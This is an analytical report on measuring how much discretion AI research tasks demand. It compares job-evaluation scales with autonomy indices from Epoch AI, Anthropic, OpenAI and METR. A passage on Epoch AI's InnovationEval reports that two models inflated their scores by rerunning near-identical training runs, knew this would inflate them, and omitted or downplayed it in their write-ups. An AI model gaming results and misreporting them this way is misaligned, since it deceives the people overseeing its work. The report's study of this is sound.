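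| Research Grade Evaluation Guide | Openness of the problem, supervision, originality and the researcher's standing | Ratings set the grade, but a researcher can equal or outrank a supervisor | Good for the assignment and guidelines; standing is irrelevant |
| Hay's freedom to act | How far the holder can act without control | Ratings help set pay, and raters usually know the job | Possible with new wording |
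| Breaugh's scales | Choice of methods, schedule and criteria, as the worker sees it | Needs no information about rank, though senior people may score higher | Possible with new wording |
| O\*NET items | General freedom to decide and to set tasks, priorities and goals | Same as Breaugh's scales | Poor, because the questions are too broad |

### Choosing methods and choosing criteria

Breaugh's distinction between methods and criteria is especially useful for research. Suppose three researchers each have a week to work on a language model's honesty. Ana has a fixed test and can use any method to raise the model's score. Ben has to follow a fixed training recipe and then decide whether the resulting model is honest enough to release. Chloe has to make the model more honest and decide how to tell whether she has succeeded.

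All three tasks take 40 hours. A single rating of autonomy might also put Ana and Ben at the same level, although Ana chooses only the method and Ben only the criterion. METR could easily include Ana's task in its suite, but for Ben's and Chloe's it would need a person to judge whether they had chosen sensible criteria.

Choosing a criterion is probably the hardest part of Chloe's week. If she counts false statements, she may end up with a model that avoids answering, but if she also penalises failures to answer, the model may guess. A poor method usually produces a low score, but a poor criterion can give a high score to a model that is no more honest than before. More experiments won't reveal the mistake if she judges them all by the same criterion.

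METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which required this kind of choice, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is only one task, but it suggests an agent could be very good at Ana's work and still poor at Chloe's.

OPM's definitions partly separate choosing methods from setting the criteria for success. In the Factor Evaluation System, level 5 complexity includes "establishing criteria", but OPM lists this as an alternative to inventing techniques or developing new information. A job can therefore reach level 5 without requiring anyone to decide what counts as success. A discretion grade would be more informative if raters scored methods and criteria separately.

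Breaugh's questions about criteria would have to change for AI agents, because they ask whether workers can influence how others evaluate them. An AI agent that rewrote the test for its own work would be cheating, but an agent with Chloe's task would have to design a test to do the work. A better question for a task would be whether the worker must decide what a good result is.

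## How do AI developers and researchers already grade autonomy?

AI companies and researchers have devised several scales for how independently AI works, mostly without drawing on Jaques or job evaluation. These scales usually measure how much of a task the AI does or how often a person steps in. Such measures are better evidence of the discretion an agent exercises, or its users grant, than of the discretion the work demands.

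### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Epoch AI made its own task list because O\*NET was too vague for AI research. The nearest O\*NET occupation has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers, which could describe almost anything an AI company does. Epoch AI replaced these with over sixty tasks, drawn from earlier work and brainstorming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises the list's six categories as deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating.

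Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It made finer distinctions among tasks that need taste, since people disagree about when AI will manage those. Its staff then rated how far current AI automates each task, using these levels (condensed here):

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
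| 1 | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

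These levels mostly measure the share of a task's available discretion that an AI system exercises. A system that labelled photographs from the 600-hour job's rulebook could reach level 5 with almost nothing to decide. An agent that worked out how far to trust the small trials of a post-training recipe would use more judgment, but it might reach only level 3 because a researcher made the final decision about scaling up the recipe.

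Looking at the ratings by category makes more sense than averaging them, because deciding what to work on usually demands more discretion than running an evaluation. The categories are only a rough guide to discretion, though, since someone watching a training run may have to judge whether to stop it, and some planning decisions are routine.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also says that AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks on its list, such as writing memos to summarise findings, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. In that case, the list would miss much of what mattered.

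### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of this kind for its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The R&D Automation Index covers the first. Anthropic reportedly gathered about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its staff, grouped them into 542 kinds of task, and had Claude rate the work from AL0 to AL5. By this estimate, 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and none was at AL5.

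At AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, AI "leads" a task, but it can do so without choosing any research direction. An agent that found and fixed the fault behind thousands of crashed training jobs would qualify if an engineer had only pointed it at the problem and approved the result. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, uses "leading" more broadly, describing the risk that AI will move from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% is therefore not evidence that Claude sets a quarter of Anthropic's research agenda.

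The index measures how much discretion Claude exercises, and Claude's permissions limit that discretion. No work reached AL5, perhaps because Claude still needs help or because Anthropic requires people to approve the output. If Anthropic dropped an approval step, some tasks would move to AL5 without any change in the model. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if AI companies coordinate on slowing down.

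The share also depends on how the company divides up its work. Suppose a company lists two kinds of task, debugging at AL4 and choosing research directions at AL2, so AI leads half the list. If the company splits debugging into nine kinds, AI leads 90% of the list, unless the tasks are weighted by something like working hours.

### What the agreement figures establish

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and a staff member reportedly chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members chose the same level only 35% of the time.

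The 97% sounds better than it is, because ratings that cluster on a few neighbouring levels will often be close by luck. Suppose 10% of ratings are AL1, 25% are AL2, 39% are AL3 and 26% are AL4. (Only the last figure comes from Anthropic.) Two raters who ignored the tasks and handed out levels at random in these proportions would match exactly 29% of the time and be within one level 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

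κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With these invented proportions, exact agreement gives a kappa of 0.42 for the model and staff but 0.08 for pairs of staff. If the ratings were spread evenly from AL0 to AL4, the kappa for pairs of staff would be 0.19, which is still poor.

Staff agree with Claude more often than with one another, but a consistent rater can produce this result without being right. Suppose each employee picks Claude's level 59% of the time and otherwise picks the level above or below with equal probability. Two employees would then match 43% of the time (0.59² + 0.205² + 0.205²), less often than each matches Claude. The reported agreement between employees is even lower, at 35%. One possible reason is that employees use AI differently for the same kind of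 task, so two people who disagree could both be right about their own work.

Based on these figures, Claude appears able to distinguish work that people still do largely by themselves from work they mostly hand over. That is useful because rating 15,000 tasks by hand would be slow. But the headline figure of 26% depends on the line between AL3 and AL4, and agreement within one level doesn't show whether Claude and staff draw that line in the same place. If staff would have rated half of the AL4 work as AL3, the figure would fall to 13%, yet all of those ratings would still count as agreeing within one level.

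The rise since February is probably more trustworthy than the 26% figure, provided Claude applied the same standard in both months. But if a lot of work was just below AL4, a modest improvement could have raised much of it to AL4 at once.

Even perfect agreement between Claude and the staff would not show that their ratings measure autonomy. Both might say that AI led a task because it wrote nearly all the code, even though an engineer had made the two decisions that determined whether the project worked.

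In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read session transcripts and classify what people were doing, then compared the labels with automatic records. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The index is harder to check because no automatic record shows who decided what. People would have to go through a sample of tasks, list the important decisions and establish who made each one.

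Outsiders may eventually do this, since Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But they may still be unable to publish much of their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

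### OpenAI's "intern" and "researcher"

OpenAI names its milestones after jobs. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. OpenAI does not specify which decisions this system would make.

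Some descriptions of the intern milestone are more ambitious. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces both deadlines to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant and then a more capable researcher. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) describes the first goal as an "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days, and the second as a full research system of many agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

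Between March and September, the length of the intern's tasks stayed the same, but the definition dropped the word "autonomous" and added requirements for well-defined tasks and human direction. The March wording came through a journalist, so OpenAI may not have changed its target. Still, the two descriptions demand very different amounts of discretion, and a measure of task length would treat them as the same achievement. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) also objects that OpenAI chose and defined its own target, then judged whether it had succeeded.

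By OPM's definitions, the intern does development rather than research, because someone else has already defined the problem. Most of its work would be level 1 on Rowbottom and Billis's scale. That fairly describes what many human interns do, though a good supervisor might also give an intern a vague question to see how they handle it.

Much of OpenAI's evidence measures the amount of agent use. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. eWeek observes that the 3.1 figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. Running time doesn't measure discretion either, because an agent can run all night on a task that leaves it nothing important to decide.

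OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and measured it in tokens (short pieces of text). Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

This is some evidence that agents make few of the big decisions, but token counts are a poor measure of judgment. An agent might explain a decision about a large training run in a page, while converting a program into another language could take millions of tokens. Even if agents did most of the planning, it would remain a small share of their output.

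More usefully, OpenAI states directly that people still choose what to work on and which ideas and results to follow up, and that people make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems. OpenAI therefore reserves the researcher's scaling-up decision for people. This tells us how much discretion OpenAI grants its agents, but not why. OpenAI could be withholding the decision because its agents would make it badly, or because it wants people to stay in control even if the agents would make it well.

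Other proposals avoid ratings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking measures such as capital's share of spending on AI research, because capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated real work. Accountants could check that share, but it could rise because a company bought more computers for the same researchers, so it needs to be considered with other evidence.

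### Safety thresholds based on seniority

AI companies also use human jobs to define thresholds in their safety frameworks, which specify the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" threshold was an AI that performs as a superhuman research scientist, or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

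OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, relied more on the nature of the work. Its "High" threshold for autonomy included open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. This wording comes closer than "mid-career" to describing the discretion a task demands, but it doesn't define "open-ended".

A threshold based on a job accounts for discretion better than a test suite does. An entry-level researcher has to interpret vague requests, notice when a plan no longer makes sense and know when to ask for help, so a model that could do the whole job would have to do these things too. But nobody has written down how much discretion the job demands, whereas OPM describes what a GS-11 researcher decides and what the supervisor decides. "Entry-level" might mean running somebody else's experiments at one company and designing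 new ones at another. A model could also know more than any senior researcher and still need as much supervision as an intern.

Without a definition of the job, companies may survey their staff instead. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could serve as a "drop-in" entry-level researcher, and relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was sceptical, partly because METR had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. The sample was also so small that even if all 16 people in a random sample had said no, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

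METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. This seems right, and it applies to any threshold that requires AI to replace a researcher completely. An agent that ran only well-specified experiments, but very quickly and cheaply, might provide that speedup without ever passing for an entry-level researcher.

By November 2026, Anthropic was applying a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that covers observed or expected speed-ups. In an amended securities filing that month, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. A threshold based on pace answers METR's objection but doesn't grade discretion, because the pace could double while people still made every major decision.

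### How much users let agents decide

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role a developer designs for the user. They illustrate their five levels with the example of a research report on generative AI use in the United States. The table summarises how the work might go at each level.

| Role of the user | How the user and agent produce the report |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and chooses sources; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
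| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan for the user to edit, they divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views; the user can pause it and request changes, but not take over |
| Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs permission for an important step |
| Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch and stop it |

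These roles measure how much discretion the user grants the agent. Writing the report is equally open-ended in every row, and an agent that writes a terrible report while the user observes still has the highest level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure autonomy and capability separately, with tests in which a user can work alongside the agent.

In their scheme, the "user" can be another AI agent. A coding agent that gets a supervising agent's approval for every step therefore has little autonomy, even if no person looks at the work. An evaluator would have to treat a whole team of agents as one agent to find out how much discretion people have given it.

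Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code looked at what users did rather than the role a developer had designed for them. Its approval figures measure how much discretion users gave the agent, though users may approve everything automatically just because the work is trivial. The agent's running time and the stops it made on its own are signs of how much discretion it used.

The study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action in advance and started watching for problems instead. Counting only approvals would therefore greatly underestimate how much experienced users supervise.

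### Autonomy as the most complex task an agent can handle

One definition combines the demands of the task with the agent's performance. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the greatest task complexity at which it succeeds often enough without help:

Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is the complexity of a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and H is the success rate the user requires, such as 80%. The measure resembles METR's time horizon but uses complexity instead of human labour time. Wang and colleagues object to using human time because it depends on both the difficulty of a task and the ability of the people who did it.

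Some researchers measure a task's complexity by counting the steps an agent takes to do it. A program merges the agent's recorded actions into steps that each have a purpose, so that a string of mouse clicks becomes "edit the layout". The task's complexity is the number of the smallest such steps. Merging keeps clumsy clicking from raising the count, but an agent that makes an unnecessary chart will still add a step or two, which makes the same task appear more complex.

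The formula can also give an agent a higher autonomy score than its results on shorter tasks support. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of one-step tasks, 90% of two-step tasks, 72% of three-step tasks, 81% of four-step tasks and less than 80% of anything longer. With the threshold H at 80%, its autonomy is four, although it falls short on three-step tasks. Small samples make such irregularities likely. Wang and colleagues say that a level should count only if the success rate passes the threshold with statistical confidence, which would help, but the formula doesn't require it.

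A more serious problem is that the number of steps in a task doesn't show how many decisions it requires. Converting a program under a strict style guide might take hundreds of steps but few decisions, while the scaling-up decision might take five steps. Wang and colleagues start from organisational researcher Robert Wood's 1986 theory, which divides complexity into three components: the number of steps, how they depend on one another, and how much uncertainty or change the worker faces. They count only the steps, because benchmark descriptions rarely contain enough information to estimate the other two, so their measure omits uncertainty, the component most closely related to discretion.

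Their validation is evidence that the step counts are sensible, but not that tasks with more steps leave the agent more to decide. They asked a language model to compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases. But they defined "more complex" to mean that a person would expect to take more steps.

Wang and colleagues recommend breaking up tasks that are too complex for an agent. If it can't implement a whole reinforcement learning algorithm reliably enough, for example, the user can ask for one component at a time. This is sensible advice, but it moves some of the discretion to whoever divides the algorithm, who has to decide what the components are and how they fit together. If a person does that, the agent's success with the components is no evidence that it could have planned the whole algorithm. The evaluator should grade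 the two models together if another AI model does the dividing.

The available tasks also limit the results. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto O\*NET's occupations and found that computing and mathematics dominated them, although these fields account for only 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to developers favouring tasks that are easy to specify and check. Outside computing, business and office work, they found few tasks of more than six steps, so however complexity is counted, the benchmarks offer little evidence of how agents would cope with a manager's ambiguous goals.

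## Do AI agents fail because tasks are long or because they leave more open?

AI agents probably fail both because tasks are long and because they leave more open, but nobody seems to have run the test that would separate the two causes. The available evidence suggests that agents do worse than expected for a task's length when they have no good way to tell whether they are succeeding. Having to choose their own method seems to cause them much less trouble.

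The test would compare tasks that take people equally long but leave them different amounts to decide. One way to run it is to add a term to the curve that METR fits to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t) − γd)

As before, t is the task's human labour time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The new term contains the task's discretion grade, d, and γ sets how much each extra grade lowers the agent's chances of success. The horizon, h, now refers to tasks with a grade of zero. If γ is zero, only length matters.

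Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours, a β of 0.6 and a γ of 0.5. It succeeds at half of the eight-hour tasks with a grade of zero, but at only 27% of those with a grade of two. It would also succeed at 27% of grade-zero tasks that take about 25 hours.

A fair test would also need raters who grade the tasks before seeing any results, agents that work without help, and scorers who hold open-ended and tightly specified tasks to the same standard. Existing studies meet only some of these conditions.

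### METR's messiness scores

METR made an early attempt to answer this question in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that agents struggled with "messy" work, so they checked the longer tasks in METR's suite for 16 features that might make real work harder than a test. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The table sorts the features by how closely they relate to discretion, which METR did not do.

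| Relation to discretion | Features |
|---|---|
| Close: the worker has to decide what a good result is | Requirements that the instructions imply but don't state; scoring that the instructions don't fully describe |
| Partial: the worker has to decide how to proceed or how to check the work | Information to seek out; no means of checking the answer; a novel situation; a real problem that nobody has simplified |
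| Slight or none | A limited resource; a starting state that is hard to restore; irreversible mistakes; a changing environment; effects that are hard to trace to a cause; an opponent that exploits weaknesses; real-time coordination; modifying oneself; improving oneself; scoring that isn't fully automatic |

METR illustrates an implied requirement with a task to train a good small model that reaches a stated accuracy. A model that took a minute to produce each token could reach that accuracy and still be useless, so the worker has to decide what else "good" means.

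Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone predicted. Each extra feature of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, and messiness scores explained a quarter of the variation that length did not. Different models also tended to do worse than expected on the same tasks, which suggests these tasks have something in common besides length.

Few tasks in the suite are messy by ordinary standards. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional messiness feature kept lowering the success rate by about eight percentage points, an agent would be 47 to 96 percentage points less likely to succeed at writing the paper than at a task of the same length and average messiness. The effect probably isn't linear over that range,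 but the calculation shows that forecasts about research depend heavily on how agents perform on messier tasks than METR had tested.

Messiness seemed to lower agents' results without slowing their progress, at least over the narrow range METR could measure. Success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite.

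This is the closest anyone has come to the test, but the eight points are a poor estimate of γ. METR chose features that it expected to trouble the models of the time, which would exaggerate the effect. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. Most importantly, a total score can't show which features made agents fail. For example, a game against a strong opponent, with a limited number of moves and no way to take one back, would have at least three of the features even though its aim is clear.

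METR also made a messier version of one task, which was to find a fact in a folder of research documents. The original question began "According to the AR report". METR removed the report's name from the question and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The report was actually called the "ARA report", so in the original version o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

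METR ran the two versions about a hundred times in total. If it split the runs evenly, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it may be a fluke. Still, an instruction can make a task harder even while leaving the agent less to decide.

### Length matters less in ordinary office work

A much larger study suggests that task length is a weak guide to failure outside software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on over 3,000 tasks from O\*NET that people do at least partly in text. Workers with experience of each job gave the models' answers more than 17,000 ratings on a nine-point scale. An answer counted as a success if it was rated 7 or higher, meaning a manager would find it at least "minimally sufficient" without edits.

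Mertens and colleagues found that, on average, making a task ten times longer reduced the success rate only from 60% to about 52%. With a slope (β) of 0.6, which is typical of METR's original tasks, the same increase would reduce it to 17%. In METR's units, the slope Mertens and colleagues found is about 0.09, well below METR's cut-off of 0.25, so by its own rule METR would not calculate a time horizon for this work.

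The relationship between task length and success also varied by job family. In about a quarter of families, success clearly fell as tasks got longer, by 6 to 23 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. In the others, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero.

They suggest that the slope may reflect how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. This would explain the difference from METR's results. A mistake in the first hour of a programming task can ruin everything built on it, while a mistake in one section of a staff newsletter leaves the other sections intact. If so, length matters mainly because longer tasks tend to have more dependent steps, and agents should have little trouble with a long task without them.

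If length explains so little, something else must determine which tasks agents fail, but the study doesn't show that it is discretion. Success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Legal questions often have several defensible answers, which fits the idea that discretion makes tasks harder, but lawyers may also be stricter raters than mechanics.

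The study is better evidence about length than about discretion because the researchers had to write out each task before giving it to a model, which settles some of what a worker would normally decide. An employee writing a market report must find out who will read it and which competitors matter, while a model that receives a complete request may only have to write the report. The raters also estimated how long the tasks take people, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Errors in those estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is.

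### Requests from researchers at AI companies

AI companies can measure how agents do on work their staff need done, rather than on tasks simplified for a test. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had become more successful at researchers' requests since January but still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

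OpenAI published further estimates in November. The table shows the share of requests that agents completed without intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human labour time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Length clearly matters here. Each row down the table doubles the task length, and each doubling halved the odds of success in March and cut them by 37% in October. That gives a β of about 0.7 for March and 0.5 for October, close to the average on METR's original tasks and far steeper than the slope for office work.

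However, longer requests at OpenAI probably also leave more for the agent to decide. A researcher who asks for half an hour's work can say exactly what she wants, but a request for a day's work will usually leave the agent some questions to settle. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, but it measures difficulty by estimated time, so we can't tell from its figures whether the agents need more steering because the tasks are longer or because they leave more open.

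On METR's suite, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour requests unaided. The comparison is rough because researchers may not have used the best model and some requests may have been impossible. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a 44-point gap, and length can't explain any of it because the tasks are about equally long. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original, more verifiable ones. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret this.

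Results for different kinds of work suggest that discretion isn't the whole explanation. EconoTimes gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes writing this software as complex coding. Serving code usually has a fairly clear goal, such as answering more requests per second without changing the answers. Someone monitoring a training run may have to judge whether to stop it, though most checks are presumably routine. If agents failed mainly because of discretion, serving code should not be so much harder than monitoring. The tasks may differ in length, but expertise and technical difficulty must matter too.

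We can also learn little from OpenAI's figures about the decisions that demand the most discretion, because people still make most of them and high-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output.

Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by difficulty into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. In an open-ended session, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

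This is the best evidence that agents are quickly getting better at open-ended work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discretion, because the four groups probably differ in length too. Staff may also have learned which problems to give Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

"Open-ended" can also mean that only the route to the answer is open. In Anthropic's example, Claude had to find the fault that was crashing the training jobs. It had almost no instructions and had to work out where to look, so it used a good deal of discretion over its method. But nobody had to decide what counted as success, because the crashes would either stop or continue.

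In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. High test scores therefore don't guarantee acceptable work in an ordinary office, though a pass mark based on employees gives little information about how far each model fell short, or why.

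### Judgments that take only minutes

If discretion is hard for agents in its own right, they should sometimes fail at open-ended tasks that take people very little time. Anthropic tested something close to this using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

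Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With 129 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure is about 56% to 72%, so the newer model probably improves on these choices more often than not.

That doesn't make it a better judge than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had gone wrong. If a researcher makes one mistake in every ten decisions, a model could choose better on most of her mistakes but worse on the rest of her decisions, and a laboratory that let it decide everything would end up with worse decisions overall. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the researcher's choice only as a baseline for comparing models over time. A random sample of decisions would be much more informative. People should also check some of the verdicts, since a Claude judge might favour ideas that resemble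 its own.

Drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America describes two results on judgment from METR's November update. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is presumably quick, so this is what one would expect if discretion causes failures independently of length. But the news report doesn't give the size of the gap, and philosophy is fairly different from AI research.

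The other task was to design new AI evaluations. No model produced a useful one, but Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Agents therefore seem to be improving at this sort of judgment too. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

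### Open methods with a fixed score

Agents did very well in two Anthropic experiments that gave them a great deal of freedom in choosing their methods but told them exactly how to measure success. This suggests that open methods are not the main obstacle.

In one test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. So a model far outperformed people on a task of this length when it could time each attempt and try again. Even several months later, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of researchers' requests of this length unaided.

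The other experiment was a research project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic set a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

Share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

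In Breaugh's terms, the agents had discretion over methods but not over criteria, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents scored nearly perfectly, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score overstated how well they had solved the problem Anthropic cared about. Someone running the whole project would have had to decide whether the score was a good guide.

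A fixed score isn't always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a new way of refining a trained model and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of SDPO, a human-designed technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, worth thousands of dollars.

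Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous assessment, or 15% after Epoch AI corrected for the method slowing down training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their own records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

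This was partly a failure of discretion. The instructions gave the models a number to raise, and the models had to decide what counted as honest evidence that a method worked. A good researcher would know that picking the best of several identical runs doesn't count, whether or not the instructions said so.

Epoch AI also tested models that knew the answer, which comes closer to varying discretion directly. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

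Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. That seems right, since agents still failed when they were given the idea. Although a paper leaves many decisions to whoever tries to reproduce it, the length and technical difficulty of the work probably explain part of the failure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This fits the idea that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it, though two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail.

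These differences affect how to read evidence that AI progress has sped up. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. Models could improve twice as fast at Anthropic's speed test without improving any faster at choosing what to research.

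### Could something else explain the failures?

Open-ended tasks differ from test tasks in several ways at once. An agent may fail at them because it lacks context, gets little feedback or faces something new, or because people score such work differently.

One of the real changes to METR's own software was to write simple comments in ten files. The people who maintained the code had little to decide and took less than five minutes, but a contractor took an hour and a half, and models failed in all 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that models knew the tools well but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Missing context could account for much of the gap between METR's suite and OpenAI's requests.

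An evaluator could test whether missing context explains the failures by giving agents the notes and past discussions that an employee would have. If their success rates rose to those on test tasks, context would be the better explanation. But context and discretion overlap, because much of what experienced employees know is how their team has already settled certain questions. Good notes therefore also reduce some of the discretion a task requires. For example, a new researcher has to decide how many repeat runs make a result convincing, unless they know that the team always does five.

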